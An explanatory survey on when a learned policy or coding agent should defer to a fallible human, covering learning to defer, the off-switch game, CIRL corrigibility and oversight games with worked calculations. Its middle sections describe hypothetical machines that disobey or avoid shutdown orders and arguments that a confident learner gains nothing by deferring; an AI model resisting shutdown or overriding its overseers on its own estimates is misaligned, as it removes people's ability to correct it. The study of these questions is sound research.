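# When a learned policy should defer to a fallible human: deferral rules, learning from human choices, and guarantees

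## The decision a learned policy faces: act alone or defer

Deferral, in machine learning, means handing a decision to a human instead of acting on a learned model's output. For example, a bank's fraud detector may send a doubtful purchase to an analyst, and an online platform's filter may send a borderline post to a moderator. Choosing which cases to defer is hard because the human makes mistakes, rarely explains a choice, and often works on questions whose right answer is never discovered. The system's designer must therefore decide when deferral will help, without being able to measure how accurate the human is.

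### A command and an operator

Consider a coding agent, a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands to finish a software task. The disk fills up while the agent is fixing a bug, and it proposes a command that would delete a folder named `old_runs`. The operator, a developer who set the task, sees only the line "Remove old run files to free disk space" and can allow or block the command. Suppose a colleague keeps the only copy of last month's measurements in that folder, and nothing in the project records this. The operator may know about the measurements, may have forgotten them, or may be about to click "allow" out of habit after approving thirty such requests since lunch.

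*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of interruption as a typical moment in work with coding agents. The paper also explains that inspecting the finished code can't replace the interruption, because a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a secret, without leaving any trace in the code.

How often a coding agent stops to ask its user depends on settings chosen in advance. According to Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode*, Anthropic's coding agent has a Manual mode that asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network access. Current versions instead start terminal sessions in an auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. No mode automatically approves a recognised attempt to delete a critical path, although users can turn that prompt off in the mode that skips most other checks.

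A *policy* is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The agent learned its policy in training, and the operator has one too, though nobody wrote it down. The *learner* is the machine that acts on a learned policy and decides whether to defer, which here is the agent. The *deferral rule* is the function that determines, for each situation, whether the learner acts or defers. The operator is a *black-box human*, meaning the learner can observe her choices, but nobody has modelled her reasoning or her pattern of errors in advance.

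*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) represents the arrangement as a triple (f, g, h) of model, deferral rule and human. For a situation x, the system outputs f(x) when g(x) = 0 and h(x) when g(x) = 1. Most methods build g from a score that estimates whether the human is more likely than the model to be right, and defer when the score passes a threshold. The human may also use facts that x leaves out, such as the colleague's measurements.

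### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The idea of deferring began in pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied systems that may decline to classify an input, such as a smudged character. The more inputs such a system declines when in doubt, the fewer mistakes it makes on the rest, and the designer chooses how to balance the two. The line of work that followed assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection and does not model the person who handles the rejected inputs.

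Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, brought that person in and named the approach *learning to defer*. Their model either predicts or passes. After a pass, an outside decision-maker chooses, with access to information that the model lacks. Write s = 1 for a pass and s = 0 for a prediction. Training a system to reject charges each case

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (fixed cost),

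while learning to defer charges

(1 − s) × (model's loss) + s × (human's loss).

The substitution changes which cases go to the human. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A system that rejects whatever it is unsure of would send those patients to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising these melanomas, the model's uncertain prediction is more likely to be right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) generalised the set-up to any number of classes and to arbitrary costs for the machine's errors and the human's. It calls the deferral rule a "rejector", a term from the older theory.

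### Slips, bias and missing facts

Because the formula includes the human's loss, it matters why she makes mistakes. Suppose the operator allows the deletion and the measurements are lost. She may have been inattentive and would have blocked it on another day. She may allow anything described as a clean-up. Or she may never have heard of the measurements and had no way to find out about them from one line of text.

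*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separates these sources of error for people who forecast events. It illustrates the split with an example in which a researcher flips a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads.

- A forecaster with no information and no flaws answers 0.25 every time. Tell her the first toss and she answers 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. Her answers now vary, but they vary with the truth. That is partial information.
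- A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time answers 0.36 when she has seen nothing. She overshoots on average, which is bias.
- A forecaster who is told the result of some unrelated toss, and takes it for the first one, also answers 0 or 0.5. Her average is right, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. That is noise.

Bias is the difference between the average judgement and the average truth. Information is the covariance between judgement and truth, or how much they move together. Noise is the variance of the judgement minus that covariance. If the forecaster hears two tosses, only one of them relevant, and believes both, her answers have a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is information and 0.125 is noise. The full model applies the same definitions to hidden continuous variables underlying the event and the forecast.

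Satopää and colleagues consider it arguably impossible to tell noise from bias in forecasts of a single event, so one lost folder cannot show whether the operator is biased or noisy. They also have to assume that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because someone who knew of them and corrected for them would produce forecasts indistinguishable from those of a person with less information but no bias or noise.

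Two rates summarise the decisions of an operator who can only allow or block. Her *catch rate* is the share of harmful proposals that she blocks when asked, and her *false-block rate* is the share of good proposals that she blocks. A bias towards approval lowers both. Slips bring the rates closer together. If an operator with rates of 90% and 10% gives the opposite of her intended answer on a random tenth of requests, her rates become 82% and 18%. Missing facts also narrow the gap, and an operator with no idea which proposals are harmful has equal rates however strict she is. The two rates therefore cannot distinguish a careless operator from an uninformed one.

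The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. A second look or a second person can catch slips. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging several forecasters' estimates works almost entirely by reducing noise. Ten operators who all approve clean-ups will approve this one too, so the remedy for bias is to measure its direction and size, then correct for it or send such requests elsewhere. If none of the operators has heard of the measurements, adding operators or correcting for bias won't reveal them. The agent has to show a listing of the folder or ask the colleague.

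### Why nobody can fully check the human

An engineer might hope to settle the matter by testing the operator as one tests a component. Three things stand in the way.

The learner sees only the user's click, not her reasoning. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer permission requests. Some read them carefully, some skim, some look only at the file name or the command, and some approve by default. All of these habits can produce the same "allow". Refusals are hardly clearer, since "block" might rule out this command or the entire approach, and Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to let users say which. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because fatigue produces the same record.

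Each case has a potential outcome for every possible decision, but only the outcome of the decision actually made can be observed. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls an example from consulting for a company that made very small loans. The data showed whether borrowers repaid the loans that officers had approved, but refused applicants had no loans to repay. It was therefore easy to evaluate a model on applications that it would have refused and the officers had approved, but hard to evaluate it on those that it would have approved and the officers had refused. Similarly, if the operator blocks the deletion, nobody learns whether the folder held anything of value. Allowing a command reveals more, but some damage leaves no trace in the code. D’Amour also points out that engineers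 can rerun a model on last month's cases, but they cannot find out how a person who had the machine's help would have decided without it.

The human may also have *private information*, facts relevant to the decision that the policy cannot observe. D'Amour describes "intangibles" that affect a human decision but are never recorded, and Mozannar and Sontag mention data that privacy rules keep from the model. Suppose the operator blocks the deletion because she remembers the measurements. Based on the project files alone, the command she blocked looks harmless. A learner that judges her by its own estimates will therefore rate her lower in the cases where asking her was most useful.

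Each obstacle would be manageable without the others, but together they mean the learner has to guess whether the human is right. If outcomes always arrived, the learner could count how often she was right and ignore her reasons. It could also assess her reasons without waiting for an outcome, if she gave them.

### Four ways to share a decision

How much guessing remains depends on the arrangement between the two, because each arrangement produces a different record.

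| Arrangement | Who has the last word | What the learner observes | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human decides in the learner's place | The human, on cases handed over | Her choice on those cases | Her choice on the cases it kept |
| The human approves or vetoes a proposal | The human, on proposals put to her | "Allow" or "block" | What she would have done instead |
| The human takes over at will | Whoever holds control at that moment | When she steps in and what she does next | Whether her silence meant consent or inattention |
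| The human receives advice | The human, always | Her decision after the advice | Her decision without it |

In the disk-space story, the operator decides in the agent's place if the agent reports a full disk and leaves her to clear it. She approves or vetoes when the one-line request appears. She takes over if she is watching the terminal and stops the agent halfway. She receives advice if the agent only suggests a command, which she can type or ignore.

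In learning to defer, as Madras and colleagues set it up, the human decides in the learner's place. The system can often still compute what the model would have done on a deferred case, and Palomba and colleagues show that the human's and model's decisions can then be compared case by case if the right answer is known. For the cases the system kept, it has no record of what the human would have chosen. These cases are not a random sample. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) observe in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* that fraud analysts review the purchases on which the model is least confident, so their record is a poor guide to how they would handle the rest.

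*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role, and these roles differ in how much control the user can take. A *collaborator* can take control of the work at any time. A *consultant* can pause the agent and request changes but can't take control directly. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs approval for something consequential, and an *observer* has only an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the choice among these roles as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step.

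### Decisions in sequence, and regret

So far we have treated each command separately, but in practice commands affect what happens later. A deletion at noon affects which tests can run at three, and a blocked command sends the agent looking for another way to free the disk. The standard model for such chains is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Here the state includes the files, the free space and the progress of the repair. The actions include every command and asking the operator. The reward is the value of finished work minus the damage done and the operator's time. Classifying a single X-ray is the special case in which the answer for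 one patient does not affect the next.

The state also includes the operator, who may give her thirtieth request of the afternoon less attention than her first. The learner cannot observe how tired she is, so the process is, strictly speaking, only partially observable, which makes the problem harder.

To say how well a learner does over a long run, theorists use *regret*, its total shortfall against a stated benchmark:

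regret after T decisions = (benchmark's total reward) − (learner's total reward).

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero. Regret depends on the benchmark. Suppose we count only destructive mistakes over 1,000 commands. The operator alone would make 12, the agent with its deferral rule makes 15, and the best possible division of labour would make 4. Regret is then 3 against the operator and 11 against the best division. A learner that matches the operator has zero regret against her but still makes 12 mistakes. If the agent and operator together made 10 mistakes, regret against her would be negative. If the agent alone would also have made more than 10, the pair would show *complementarity*, meaning that they do better together than either would alone.

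An engineer can seldom calculate these figures from the logs, because the operator never did the 1,000 tasks alone and the outcomes of the commands she blocked are unknown. Theorists instead prove upper bounds on regret from assumptions about the human. These bounds are only as useful as their assumptions and the benchmark against which regret is measured.

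## When asking a fallible human is worth it

Regret concerns a long run of decisions. For a single decision, asking is worthwhile if the learner expects a better outcome from the human's answer than from the best it can do without her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized this comparison in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot could have a reason to let a person switch it off. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) stress in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the same mathematics applies to any agent that can leave a decision to a human.

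### The value of one question

The learner has an action in mind, such as deleting `old_runs`. Let U be what that action is worth to the human, compared with leaving things as they are, which counts as 0. In the game the human knows U, so an operator who lacks information that the agent has is a separate problem. The learner has only a probability distribution over U, and it has three possible moves:

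- act at once, which yields U;
- drop the action, which yields 0 (in the original game, the robot switches itself off);
- propose the action and wait, which yields U if the human allows it and 0 if she blocks it.

Write π(U) for the probability that she allows an action worth U. Proposing is then worth E[π(U)U], where E is the learner's average over the values it thinks possible. Without her, the learner would act if E[U] were positive and drop the action otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

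Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so she keeps every good outcome and turns every bad one into 0. Δ is then the average harm she prevents if the learner would otherwise have acted, or the average gain she preserves if it would otherwise have dropped the action. The game's main theorem is that Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the learner thinks U could be either positive or negative.

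Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes a case in which an assistant may book an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60, booking outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because the user approves 60% of the time and the booking is then worth 30 on average. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that the user wants the hotel. Asking is still better, but only slightly, since it is worth 40.5 and booking outright is worth 40.

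Certainty removes the advantage. If the learner is sure that the action is worth some number u, then

- Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) when u is 0 or more;
- Δ = uπ(u) when u is negative.

(*The Off-Switch Game* mistakenly swaps these two cases.) Neither expression can exceed 0, and each equals 0 only if the human makes no mistake that matters. A learner that is certain therefore gains nothing by deferring to a rational human and expects to lose by deferring to a fallible one. This holds even if the learner's certainty is unjustified.

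Asking a human gains nothing if her choices are unrelated to U. If she allows every action with the same probability p, proposing is worth p × E[U], which never exceeds max(E[U], 0). An operator who clicks "allow" on everything approves every good command, but asking her is worth exactly as much as acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which may also switch a robot off but provides no evidence about whether the robot's plan was bad.

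### A human who makes mistakes

Real operators fall between the rational human and the lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them with the noisily rational human, who allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

At β = 0 the human is rational, and as β grows her answers become closer to random. She makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She allows an action worth exactly β about 73% of the time, and one worth 3β about 95% of the time.

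If the learner's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into a benefit and a cost. For a normal variable, the average of U × π(U) equals μ times the average of π plus σ² times the average slope of π. Putting this into the formula for Δ gives

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules what the learner would have done. The second term is what the learner would lose if those overrulings came at random. The first term is the compensation: it grows with the learner's uncertainty and with how steeply the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value. If the slope is zero or negative on average, asking can't help.

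In the paper's example of a negative sum, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy estimate of each customer's U, and varied how uncertain the robot was afterwards. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to ask but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

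The error rate at which asking stops being worthwhile depends heavily on what the learner already believes. Neth returns to the assistant that is 90% sure about the hotel, and supposes that the user's answer misrepresents her wishes with probability ε, whatever those wishes are. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which falls below the 40 from booking outright once ε passes about 1.2%. For the less certain assistant, which believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking outright is worth 10, so that assistant should keep asking until the error rate reaches about 31%.

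Neth also distinguishes receiving information from deferring, which the original paper treats as closely related. A classic theorem in decision theory says that free information never lowers the expected result of someone who updates correctly and maximises expected value. But a learner that defers also gives up the right to act against the answer, so it can value everything its user tells it and still have a reason not to let her decide. At an error rate of 2%, hearing the user's answer doesn't change the confident assistant's expected result, since it would book the hotel whatever she replied, but being bound by her answer lowers that result by about 0.3.

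### Five statistics

The noisily rational human is a convenient but restrictive model, because a single number β determines both how often she blocks bad actions and how often she blocks good ones. Suppose a good command is worth 10, a bad one is worth −30, and a reviewer blocks 60% of bad commands and 5% of good ones. Blocking 60% of bad commands requires a β of about 74, at which she would also block 47% of good ones. Blocking only 5% of good commands requires a β of about 3.4, at which she would block practically every bad one. No β gives both rates, because the model cannot represent someone who leans towards approval.

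Wängberg and colleagues dropped both the formula for π and the normal distribution. They showed that the learner's best move depends on only five statistics:

- the probability p that the action is good (U at least 0);
- the average gain G from a good action;
- the average loss L from a bad one;
- the probability that the human allows a good action;
- the probability that she blocks a bad one.

The last of these is the catch rate, c, and the probability that she allows a good action is 1 − f, where f is the false-block rate. The values of the three moves are then

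- acting: pG − (1 − p)L;
- dropping the action: 0;
- asking: p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − c)L.

A reader who checks this against the paper will find a different symbol in its main theorem, Theorem 9. The printed statement multiplies the loss by the probability that the human correctly blocks a bad action. It should use the probability that she wrongly allows one, as the paper's own proof does. The corollary that compares acting with asking contains a misprint too, so it is safer to subtract the values directly. If asking also has a cost k, for the human's time and the delay, asking beats acting when

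(1 − p)cL − pfG > k.

In words, the harm she stops must exceed the good work she blocks by more than the price of the question.

### The coding agent's sums

Suppose that 80% of the commands a coding agent wants to run are good, with a gain of 10 each, and 20% are bad, with a loss of 30. Asking costs 1. Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 per command, and asking is better when

6 × catch rate − 8 × false-block rate > 1.

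A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false-block rate of 5% scores 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. Subtracting 1 for the interruption leaves the agent 2.2 per command better off than acting alone. A reviewer with a catch rate of 13.6%, which researchers measured in a study of human review, and a false-block rate of 3% scores 0.82 − 0.24, or about 0.58. The weaker reviewer does more good than harm, but not enough to make up for the interruption. Asking her would be worth it if the interruption penalty were half as large, or if her catch rate rose to about 21%.

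False blocks have the larger multiplier because good commands are four times as common as bad ones, even though each bad command subtracts three times as much from the total as a good one adds. A reviewer who blocked commands at random would therefore lower the total on average.

The comparison changes when acting alone has a negative value. If the loss from a bad command rises to 50, acting is worth 8 − 10 = −2. An agent without a reviewer should then skip the command and get 0, so asking a reviewer must be worth more than 0, not just more than −2.

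| Move | Value per command if a bad one costs 30 | Value per command if a bad one costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 2 | −2 |
| Drop the command | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a reviewer at 60% and 5% | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Ask a reviewer at 13.6% and 3% | 1.58 | −1.88 |
| Ask a reviewer who makes no mistakes | 7 | 7 |

With the higher loss, using the weak reviewer (−1.88) is slightly better than acting alone (−2). The right decision is not to run the command at all, but an engineer who compared only those two rows would conclude that the review was worth having.

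So far the 80% has been an average over all commands, but an agent can usually tell a risky command from a routine one. Suppose the loss is again 30 and the chance of harm varies between commands, while the reviewer's rates stay the same. With the reviewer at 60% and 5%, the agent should ask when the chance of harm is between about 8% and 40%, act without asking when it is lower, and drop the command without asking when it is higher. With the reviewer at 13.6% and 3%, the agent should never ask at this loss and this penalty for asking, because asking beats acting only when the chance of harm is above 30% and beats dropping the command only when it is below 24%.

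Constant rates are a strong assumption. A reviewer may well be better at spotting some kinds of harm than others, in which case it could be worth asking her only about those.

### When the learner's model of the human is wrong

All of these calculations use the learner's own estimates. Suppose the coding agent estimates that 2% of its commands are harmful, but 20% are. This error makes the better reviewer useful, but it also leads the agent to calculate that asking her would lose 1.13 per command. The agent therefore never asks, and misses the 2.2 she would have added.

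Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, bases an objection to the off-switch game on this point. The game belongs to a wider framework, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a machine pursue the same goal but only the human knows what it is. In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe move worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky move is worth either 2 or −50. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so the machine uses 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty machine calculates the risky move's value as 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky move whatever the human recommends and whatever it has inferred about θ.

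The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games. Those games lower the average payoff over all games by 2.5, and the rest cannot make up for this because no game has a payoff above 2. Giving the human a shutdown order does not help, because the faulty machine calculates a higher expected payoff from continuing. If the engineers instead hard-code the machine to stop when told, the human has a strategy with an average payoff of 0.9. Even that fails if the machine can find a way to avoid receiving the order.

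None of this contradicts the theorem, which assumes that the learner starts from a correct prior (its belief before it sees any evidence). Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for cases where something in the system has gone wrong. A guarantee that requires an error-free reward function and prior may not hold in those cases.

Neth reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a bug. The off-switch game was attractive because designers find it hard to write down what people want, and with a learner that always deferred, they wouldn't have to. Once the human can err, whether the learner defers depends on its prior, and a good prior over human wishes is presumably just as hard to write down.

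Defenders of the approach have several answers. In an opening note to *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, one contributor remarks that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. (The post calls a machine "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or shut it down.) The contributor adds that, as far as they know, the game's authors never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. That is fair to the authors, but it doesn't help the engineer, who still can't use the model to check whether the model is right.

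The learner could test its model by predicting the human's orders for a while, and defer permanently if the predictions are poor. Carey's counterexample is a machine that represents two different actions, one better and one worse, as a single action. It records the human choosing that action every time, scores its predictions as perfect, and then performs the worse action from then on. The test catches many errors, but it cannot catch an error in how the machine represents what it observes.

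A more promising answer is to stop deriving obedience from the learner's beliefs. Carey calls for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and that the system has no incentive to remove. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* takes a related approach, making deference a separate objective from the task reward and ranking the objectives strictly. A modest everyday version is the prompt that Anthropic's coding agent shows by default before it deletes a critical path, regardless of how the agent evaluates the deletion.

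*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) sets out what such a design must achieve. The machine has to obey every shutdown request. The human has to be *vigilant*, meaning she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, carrying on would be worse than stopping. And shutting the machine down must do no harm on average. Under these conditions, the human can't expect to end up worse off than at the neutral level of 0, because she stops the machine wherever carrying on would be worse. The outcome is therefore, on average, at least as good as always stopping, which does no harm on average.

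This argument does not use the machine's beliefs, so the sign error does not arise. It depends instead on the human being vigilant. Vigilance requires a 100% catch rate on the harms she could recognise but allows any false-block rate, so a person who always orders a shutdown counts as vigilant. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that ensuring vigilance with certainty is a strict demand, and that both vigilance and harmless shutdown are defined by the human's true values, which nobody can write down.

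An agent can reasonably use its own estimates to decide whether to interrupt a human about a routine command. For a command that could do lasting damage, it should follow a fixed rule about when to ask, because the human's answer is meant to check those estimates.

### Answers beyond "allow" and "block"

A learner can also misjudge the human because of the answers it permits her to give. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, start one step earlier than the original game. The human first sends a message, which consists of choices she has made between pairs of options. From these the learner estimates what each option is worth to her, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values instead of a single figure. It then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo or defers. (How much such choices reveal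 about a person's aims is a large subject of its own.)

The earlier conclusions still hold. Deferring to a rational human is always optimal for an uncertain learner, and deferring to a fallible one is never optimal for a learner without uncertainty. A learner facing both uncertainty and human error must calculate whether deferring is worthwhile. If sending messages carries any penalty, a learner without uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 human utility functions, with 30 noisy choices from each. A learner that kept only its best estimate never deferred, whereas all three methods that retained some uncertainty sometimes did.

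Benavoli and colleagues object that Wängberg and colleagues treat an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. The objection matters little when she makes a single choice between "allow" and "block", because the only mistake she can make is to choose the worse option. It matters more when she can also decline to choose, and the signalling game allows two reasons for declining.

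Sometimes two options are too close in value for the human to tell apart. She picks one only if it beats the other by more than some threshold, and otherwise says that either will do. In that case, deferring yields a pair of possible values, each reduced by a small penalty for the vague answer, so the learner needs a rule for comparing a pair with a single number. A cautious rule defers only if the lower value is at least as high as the value of the best alternative to deferring, and a permissive rule defers if the higher value is. A learner that knows both options' values exactly should not defer when they differ by less than her threshold.

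At other times her values conflict. Deleting `old_runs` frees the disk but makes last month's results impossible to reproduce, and she may have no way to weigh one against the other. The learner can then rank one option above another only when it is better by every measure, so it cannot rank many pairs. When it can, the pattern is much as before. Benavoli and colleagues expect a learner to defer more often when values conflict, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one, but they have not proved it.

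*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that a person forced to choose between options she cannot rank may choose differently on different days, and that the learner will treat this as noise. Suppose an operator allows half of the clean-ups and blocks the other half because each time she is torn between freeing disk space and keeping records. Her choices look the same as coin tosses. By the formula for Δ, the agent should then stop asking her about clean-ups, although these are the decisions that most need a person's judgement. Letting her answer that she cannot choose would avoid this problem.

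*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a different use for a third answer. In a game of 100 rounds, there are two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The learner proposes the bad action, and the human orders it to shut down. The learner would comply if the game had only one round, but with 99 rounds left, its best plan is to disobey and propose the other action. If the human can also say "wait", she will say that whenever something better remains to be tried. An order to shut down then implies that nothing better remains, so the learner has no reason to resist it.

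In longer games, a learner that asks before every step also burdens the human in proportion to the number of steps, like the post's household robot that seeks permission to pick up a mug, rinse a plate and touch a cushion. Asking about a whole plan at once reduces this burden, but people judge long plans less accurately than single actions, so their answers are less useful. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies this trade-off over many steps and lets the human choose whether to look at all. The off-switch game is the special case with one decision and a human who always looks.

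## What a request tells the human

In the off-switch game, the human knows what the proposed action is worth. In practice, the learner has often seen something that she can't see, such as the files in a folder or a crack in a shelf. Her best answer then depends on how she interprets the request. She can treat a request as a warning if the learner asks only when it has found a problem, but she learns nothing from being asked if it asks before every step.

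Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, calculated how much this difference matters. A contextual bandit is a repeated decision problem in which an action earns a reward but doesn't affect which situations come up later. This simplification allows exact answers for a single round.

### A game with two secrets

The learner knows whether its proposal is safe or hazardous. The human knows her own priorities, for instance how she weighs speed against damage. Each round has four steps:

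1. Both sides see the situation and the proposed action, which comes from a fixed policy.
2. The learner either *plays*, meaning that it acts at once, or *asks*. At the same time, the human decides whether she would *trust* the learner or *oversee* it if it asked.
3. The action goes ahead if the learner plays, or if it asks and she trusts. If it asks and she oversees, she can let the action run or stop it for that round.
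4. Both sides see what happens and update their beliefs.

The learner and the human receive the same reward, which is the value of the outcome to the human minus a penalty for any request and any oversight. They have no conflict of interest, so they go wrong only because each lacks information the other has. In a single round, the learner should never ask if it expects the human to trust it, because the action would go ahead anyway and the request would only add a penalty.

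### The damaged rack

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast, long-reach grasp of an item on a top shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the grasp is likely to bring down the stack. The floor operator has no background in robotics and can't see the bracket.

She values a toppled stack at −1000, a dropped item at −700, an ordinary pick at 0, a fast pick at 500 and a fast but slightly misaligned pick at 200. With a damaged bracket, the stack topples 70% of the time and the item drops 20% of the time, so the grasp is worth −840 on average. On a sound rack, 80% of grasps are fast and 15% are fast but slightly misaligned, so the average is 430.

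The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so her average payoff from the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would allow it. If she infers nothing from a request, she would allow it even when the robot asks. The robot can predict that asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask, and the hazardous grasp goes ahead.

Now suppose the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from a request that the grasp is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot doesn't know her priorities. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to her wanting the grasp stopped and 0.5 to her valuing the retrieval at zero or more even with a damaged bracket. When there is a hazard, asking therefore gains 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 on average. Hazards occur in 30% of cases, so the average gain over never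 asking is 96.

| When the robot asks | What the operator takes a request to mean | Average gain over never asking |
|---|---|---|
| Only when there is a hazard | Danger | 96 |
| Only when there is a hazard | Nothing | −30 |
| Every time | Nothing, correctly | −100 |

If the robot also asked about some safe grasps, and an operator who feared a hazard stopped those too, the gain would shrink. It would disappear only if the robot asked about more than 44% of safe grasps.

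Part of the failure occurs because Tong's robot can only play or ask, whereas the learner in the off-switch game could also drop the action. A robot with that option could leave the item on the shelf, which would be better than playing unless the other kind of operator valued the hazardous retrieval at more than 840.

### Two thresholds

An operator who infers nothing from requests will oversee only if she already thinks a hazard is likely enough. Her threshold is 430 / (430 + 840), or about 0.34, and her belief is slightly lower at 0.30, so she does not oversee.

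Under the best joint rule, the threshold instead applies to the operator's priorities. Asking about a hazard is worthwhile if the chance that she would want the grasp stopped exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. The chance of a hazard affects only how often the pair benefits, not the threshold, because a credible request removes all doubt about the hazard.

The two rules leave a region of avoidable harm between them, where the chance that the human would want the grasp stopped is above 0.12 but her belief in a hazard is 0.34 or less. In this region, the robot has information that the action is dangerous and that stopping it would help, but nobody stops it.

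Oddly, this means an operator who minds stacks falling would be better off if the chance of a hazard rose from 0.30 to 0.35. She would then oversee, so the robot would start asking, and her average payoff would rise from 49 to about 245. If the robot's requests were credible, she would get 271 even with the chance of a hazard at 0.30.

Tong concludes that the 0.34 threshold results from requests that lack credibility, and recommends interfaces that make requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. The same numbers apply to Tong's second example, a coding agent that finds a hidden timing bug before restructuring a login system for a chief executive who can't read the code. If the agent also asks about every routine edit, its request about the bug looks like the others, and the problem is worse if the executive approves requests out of habit.

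### What repetition can repair

If the same hazard persists from round to round, the operator's belief about it can change. In *passive learning*, the robot keeps playing and she watches the results. In the warehouse, a single grasp is enough to make her oversee from the second round on. Stacks never topple and items never drop on a sound rack, so either event proves the hazard. Even an ordinary pick is twice as likely with a damaged bracket as with a sound one, so it raises her belief in the hazard from 0.30 to 0.46. But by the time she starts overseeing, the first grasp has already lost 840 on average.

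Learning takes longer when the evidence is ambiguous. If every outcome is possible with or without a hazard, the expected number of rounds lies between L/η and (L + M)/η. Here L is the distance in log-odds from the operator's belief to her threshold, η is the average evidence from one outcome, and M is the most evidence that one outcome can give. Suppose failures follow 20% of hazardous proposals and 10% of safe ones. An operator who starts at 0.30 would need between 4 and 20 rounds on average to pass 0.34, while the robot kept doing damage. Passive learning also fails if she never notices the damage, as could happen with `old_runs`.

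In *credible signalling*, the robot asks only when there is a hazard, even though she will trust it the first time. Tong assumes that she takes the request into account only from the next round. The average reward in the first round is then −940. After that, she stops every hazardous grasp, and each request reduces the reward by 100. Credible signalling is better than playing for ever if the chance that she would want the grasp stopped exceeds 0.12/γ, where γ is the weight of next round's reward relative to this round's. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 0.13.

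Tong did not compare signalling with passive learning. In the warehouse, signalling is slightly worse because the operator starts overseeing in the second round either way, and the first request adds 100 to the total cost. Signalling should help more when the operator can learn little from outcomes. The harder problem is that the operator and the robot must already agree that a request means danger, and the operator cannot learn this from a robot that never makes requests.

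### When more autonomy does no harm

*The Oversight Game*, from which Tong took the four moves, lets actions affect later situations but assumes that both sides can see everything relevant. Its main theorem concerns a learner that switches from asking to playing in some situation because doing so raises its own expected reward. Under two conditions, the switch cannot make the human worse off:

- The game is a *Markov potential game*. This means that a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes policy.
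- Asking is a burden. The human's value equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the learner's policy, and this remainder does not fall when the learner plays instead of asking.

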